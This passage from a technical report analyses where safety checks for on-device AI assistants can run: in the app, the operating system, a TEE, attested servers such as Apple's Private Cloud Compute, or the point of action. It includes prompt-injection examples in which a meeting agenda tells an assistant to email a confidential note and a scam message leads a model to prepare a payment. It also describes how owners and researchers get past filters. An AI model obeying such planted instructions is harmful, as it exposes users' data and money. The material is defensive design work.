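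He also lists the effect he expects from each principle, but has not measured any of them. He suggests repeating the attacks with each principle alone, and then with the principles combined. *Countermind* (2025), a companion blueprint, combines several of the principles in one layered design. It would authenticate each request before the model receives it, restrict the model's internal activity while it writes, and keep a log that reveals tampering. Schwarz acknowledges that the design still needs empirical evaluation.

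Until someone does that work, plan revalidation is probably the safest of the three to rely on. A developer can write the final check on a payment as ordinary code, whereas a label in a prompt is only more text, which the model may ignore.

### Older rules that still apply

Five more rules come from computer security and are older than language models. The evidence for them is stronger, although much of it comes from systems that violated them. The evidence for the last rule comes from *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026), which tested updates on a small computer with no network connection.

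| Rule | Who recommends it | Evidence | In a messaging assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediate every request | Anderson | SAFESHIELD stopped far fewer harmful requests when rejected ones could continue | Every route to the payment function goes through the same check |
| Treat a client's verdict as advice | MITRE | Ibrahim and colleagues bypassed restrictions in most of the apps they studied | The bank makes its own decision, whatever the phone reports |
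| Check the form that the app will display or execute | Follows from Anderson's rule that nothing may bypass the check | The test attack on Apple's guardrails relied on text that changed after the check | The check reads the account number and amount, not the model's description of them |
| Grant least privilege | Chung and Badhe, and Schwarz | KNOX prevented every forbidden operation only once it also restricted the agent's access | The part that reads messages can't send money |
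| Plan for updates and revocation | Feretzakis and Papaspyridis | Signature and file checks accepted six of nine invalid updates | The phone refuses an old version of the filter |

Least privilege also applies to what a piece of text can authorise. Chung and Badhe give an invented example in which an assistant is preparing someone for a meeting, and the agenda contains an instruction to email a confidential note to an outside address. Under their rule, text that the assistant retrieves can't add a recipient or widen what a tool may do, so the software should refuse. They add that one logged refusal is evidence only about that attempt, and that to show the control is robust, a developer needs to test a range of cases and repeat the tests after each update.

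### What a server adds and what it costs

A provider that runs both the model and its filter on a server keeps control of the filter and can notice repeated attempts to get past it. The provider can also fix the filter faster, because a phone that updates once a month could run a faulty one for weeks.

Moving only the filter to a server gives the provider almost no additional control, because an owner who has altered the app can still ignore the filter's result. Users also lose privacy and offline use. The provider could use the prompts it receives to improve the classifier, but an owner who wants to avoid the filter can stop sending them.

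*Securing LLMs in the Wild* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists four reasons organisations move models off the cloud: to control sensitive data, comply with regulations, reduce delay, and depend less on outside providers. Delay may matter least for a short text check. If a message took 80 milliseconds to reach a server and return, and the check took 50, the total would be 130 milliseconds, about the same as *LiteLMGuard* needs on a phone. A weak connection could make the server check take far longer, and without a connection the check could not run.

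A server can also run a larger model on more text. In the developer talk *Build with the new Apple Foundation Model on Private Cloud Compute*, Apple (2026) compares its on-device and server models. The on-device model works offline with no limit on requests, but handles only 4,096 tokens at a time, or 8,192 on newer devices. The server model handles 32,768 tokens and can reason before it answers, but it needs a connection and each user has a daily limit. A filter with the smaller token limit would have to read a long document in pieces, and might miss a request whose meaning depends on several of them.

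### How private can a server be?

With Private Cloud Compute, Apple tries to run a model on a server without being able to read what users send. Before the phone sends anything, the server has to prove what software it is running. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which a phone proves itself to a server, and it works because the phone can withhold the user's data.

According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, published in 2024, a request goes through these steps:

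1. The phone obtains tokens showing that it may use the service. Apple signs them without seeing their final form, so it can't later connect a token with the person who received it.
2. The phone receives a list of available servers. It accepts only those whose attested software matches a release in a public log, and encrypts the request so that only they can read it.
3. A relay run by another company passes the request on. The relay can see the phone's network address but not the request. Apple's servers can read the request but never receive the address.
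4. The server runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the user's data.

The servers have no remote login for staff and no general-purpose logging. Apple also committed to publishing the software for every release within 90 days of the release appearing in the log. Apple could still release a version that recorded users' requests, but doing so would leave permanent evidence for researchers to find.

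With this privacy, Apple loses some of a server's usual advantages. It still controls the model and can fix the software centrally. But without records of what people ask, its staff can't study the requests that got past a filter. To suspend someone who keeps rewording a harmful request, the service would have to link that person's requests, which the tokens are meant to prevent. Each encrypted request contains a longer-lived token that Apple has reserved for acting against abuse, but hasn't yet used for that purpose.

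#### What outsiders found

Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues examined Apple's software on a Mac and an iPhone in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026) and confirmed that the devices use the published protocol. They also found that the model's answers didn't depend on earlier requests, as expected if the servers delete those requests.

The servers checked tokens less strictly than Apple's documents described. They accepted some single-use tokens more than once and didn't verify that the two kinds of token in a request belonged together. Help Net Security's *Apple Intelligence flaw kept stolen tokens reusable on another device* describes similar findings by other researchers. These flaws mainly weaken Apple's control over who uses the service and don't reveal what users wrote. One finding does affect privacy, because a server that processes a request receives enough information to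 link it with others from the same long-lived token. Apple responded to Dittmar and colleagues by clarifying its documentation but did not change the checks.

The study also shows the difference between a restriction on a device and one on a server. Apple lets only approved apps contact the service, and the Mac enforces this. The researchers turned off the Mac's protections and sent their own requests. But they couldn't remove the server's limits, which blocked a token after about 1,000 requests in a day and could disable it for a month or more. This slowed the researchers, who had to collect tokens from several devices to finish their tests. Apple enforced these limits without knowing what the researchers asked.

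Dittmar and colleagues couldn't see inside Apple's servers. They also couldn't rebuild the published programs from source code, so they had no direct way to confirm that the programs match the code. For users, the more immediate problem may be not knowing when their data leaves the phone. The system decides without telling them, and they can't restrict it to the local model. On the version of macOS tested, proofreading stayed on the device, while summaries and suggested replies used the server. According to the paper, every email goes to the server once a user turns on Apple's AI features, but its table lists automatic email previews as local.

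Apple (2026) published an Ernst & Young examination of the controls over how Apple prepares servers for the system. Chung and Badhe point out that the examination is not evidence of how the AI service behaves. They also distinguish a report that a user can export after the data is sent from a notice that appears beforehand.

The system has changed since the study's tests ended in March 2026. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, some requests now run on Google's servers with Nvidia chips. Apple still approves all the software, and it added a public record of the hardware. But it phased in the full set of protections during a preview in summer 2026, so the earlier results don't automatically apply to the current system. Google also has its own similar system, Private AI Compute, for sensitive data such as end-to-end encrypted messages and screen contents.

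Attested servers therefore reduce the loss of privacy considerably. The user no longer has to rely only on a promise that staff won't read the data, but still has to trust the hardware, the company that signs the software, and the separation between Apple and the relay. Checks on these servers also can't run when the phone is offline.

### Devices that are often offline

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis sort devices into five groups by how they connect. Their study concerns assistants that answer questions from stored documents, so the last column of this table extends their scheme to safety filters.

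| Group | Connection | How updates arrive | Where safety checks can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Always online, with at least part of the work in the cloud | Continuously | On a server, for everything |
| C1 | Online, but the model runs locally | Frequently | On the device, with a server for actions and difficult cases |
| C2 | Able to work offline, with periodic connections | At scheduled times | On the device. Actions can wait for a server |
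| C3 | No routine two-way connection | As signed files, through approved channels | On the device only |
| C4 | No physical connection to outside networks | By hand, for example on a memory stick | On the device only, after local staff have tested the filter |

Most phones are in C1 or C2. A phone in C2 can draft messages on a plane, but it can't receive notice that the provider has found a flaw in the phone's filter.

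The researchers tested how such a device handles bad updates, using signed bundles of documents on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer. Checking only the signature and the files' fingerprints caught three of nine invalid bundles. The device accepted outdated and expired bundles, one made for different software, and two signed with a key that the publisher had revoked. A stricter program also checked the version number, expiry date, software compatibility and key status. It rejected all nine and took almost the same time, about 4.5 milliseconds. The first version of this program mistakenly accepted one of the bundles with a revoked key, which shows how easily a developer can get such checks wrong.

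A filter's weights, policy and threshold could carry the same information. But the test assumed that an attacker can't reset the version number stored on the device, and the expiry check relied on the device's clock. An owner with full control of a phone could change the version number and the clock unless secure hardware protected them. A device also can't reject a revoked key until it receives notice of the revocation.

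The developer has to decide what happens when a filter expires offline. Suppose it expires after 30 days and a sailor spends 45 days at sea. The phone can disable the assistant for the last 15 days, or it can keep using the old filter, which gives anyone who knows of a flaw 15 more days to exploit it. For someone who wants the filter, an old version with a warning is better than no assistant. Disabling the assistant makes sense only if the filter has to restrain the owner and a harmful answer would be serious enough to justify leaving the owner without the assistant.

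An update can be correctly signed and still contain false passages or faulty settings. The researchers added 150 false passages to a bundle and signed it with the correct key, and the device accepted it. The model had answered all 30 selected questions correctly before the update, but answered none correctly afterward. It gave the planted answer to 14, declined to answer 15 and gave a different wrong answer to one. Further checks on the answers caught only one of the 14. Similarly, if a developer signs a filter with the wrong threshold, every phone will install it, so the developer has to find such mistakes before signing.

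This was a small study of one device, and both researchers work for a company that sells related software. Still, the signature results don't depend much on the hardware, because the invalid bundles carried valid signatures.

### Matching the place to the adversary

The next table compares six places to run a check, for each of the parties introduced earlier. It leaves out the willing user, since a filter in any of these places can help someone who wants it. It groups malware with resellers because both may control the operating system. The TEE row assumes that the model and the filter both run inside the TEE, and the server row assumes that both run on the server.

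| Place | Owner who wants it off | Outsider's content | Another app | Malware or reseller | Platform provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's weights | Weak. The owner can reword requests or replace the model | Weak. The model may follow instructions in what it reads | Covers every request, but unreliably | None, if they can alter the weights | None, if the provider supplies the model |
| App | Delays the owner | As good as the classifier | Covers only requests made through this app | None | None |
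| Operating system | Works until the owner takes control of the system | As good as the classifier | Strong | None | None |
| TEE | Strong for this model, apart from rewording and physical attacks | As good as the classifier | Strong | Protects the filter, but not what the user types or sees | None, unless outsiders can verify the code |
| Server | Strong for the server's model, and can limit repeated attempts. None for a local model | As good as the classifier, and quick to repair | Strong, if the server identifies the app | Same as for the TEE | None, unless someone else runs the server or outsiders can verify it |
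| Point of action | Strong for the action. None for text | Strong, if fixed rules limit the action | Strong, if the service identifies who is asking | Limits the damage, but malware may imitate the owner | Limits the damage, if another organisation runs the service |

The outsider's column varies the least. Moving a classifier from an app to a TEE or a server makes it harder to remove, but an outsider attacks by writing a misleading message, which doesn't require removing the classifier. The developer gains more by limiting what the assistant can do after the classifier makes a mistake.

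The point of action is where a request takes effect, such as the server that processes a payment. A check there doesn't depend on why the model made the request. It can't prevent harm that comes directly from the model's output, such as harmful instructions that someone reads on the screen.

### A messaging assistant that can send money

One example is an assistant that uses a local model on an ordinary phone. It drafts messages offline, reads incoming messages, sends replies and makes payments. The messages are end-to-end encrypted.

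| Function | Check on the phone | Check elsewhere | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a message | Input and output checks in the operating system | None | The owner rewords the request, disables the filter or uses another model |
| Read incoming messages | A fraud classifier, and a label marking the text as a stranger's | None by default. The user can choose to send a doubtful message to an attested server | The classifier misses a message, and the model believes it or follows its instructions |
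| Send a reply | The owner approves the final text and recipient | The messaging service limits how many messages an account can send | The owner sends something harmful, or malware sends messages as the owner |
| Make a payment | The owner approves the payee and amount, taken from the payment request itself | The bank applies its own limits and can refuse | The owner approves a fraudulent payment, or malware imitates the owner |

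**Drafting** is the hardest function to control. The filter will stop some people from getting help writing a threatening message, but a determined owner can get the text another way, even if a trusted execution environment (TEE) protects the filter. The developer would therefore be misleading people if it promised that the phone can't produce such a message.

The messaging service can't read an encrypted message, but the recipient's phone can. A classifier on the phone could hide a threatening message behind a warning, and the sender couldn't switch it off. The classifier might miss the threat and wouldn't stop it from arriving, but the recipient would control the filter and may well want to keep it.

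**Reading messages** calls for a local check because the content is private and the user may be offline. The phone could send only the messages its local classifier is unsure about to an attested server with a larger model. If that were 5% of messages, the other 95% would stay on the phone. But the uncertain messages might also be the most personal, and their senders never agreed to share them, so this option should be off unless the user turns it on. A scammer could also write a message that the local classifier confidently accepts, and it would never reach the server.

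A server can check **payments** without limiting offline use, because a phone can't complete a payment offline anyway. The user also loses little privacy, since the bank already has to know who is paying whom and the check doesn't require access to the conversation.

In the dinner example, suppose the owner owes the friend £40 and the bank has given the assistant its own access to the account, which allows payments only to people the owner has paid before, up to £50 a day. The scammer's message gets past the classifier, and the model prepares a payment to the new account. Code on the phone should reject the payment, because a stranger's message can't add a payee. If someone has disabled that code, the bank still refuses the payment because the payee is new.

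With these limits, a scam message that the classifier misses can't by itself lead the assistant to pay a stranger. Without them, the classifier would be the only protection. If it had an independent 94% chance of catching each scam message, and scammers sent 50, the chance of missing at least one would be about 95% (1 − 0.94⁵⁰).

If the phone is offline when the owner asks for the payment, the assistant can prepare it and wait for a connection. The bank should apply its rules when the request arrives rather than accept the phone's earlier approval, because the account or the bank's information about the payee may have changed since then.

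The bank can still make the wrong decision. The scammer might persuade the owner to add the new account personally, and the request would then look legitimate. Malware could use the assistant's access to pay an existing payee who is working with the attacker. In that case, the daily limit caps the loss at £200 if the owner notices after four days. Malware with full control of the phone might use the owner's banking app, which has higher limits. Confirming large payments on a second device would help against this because the malware would have to compromise both devices. It wouldn't help an owner whom the scammer has convinced.
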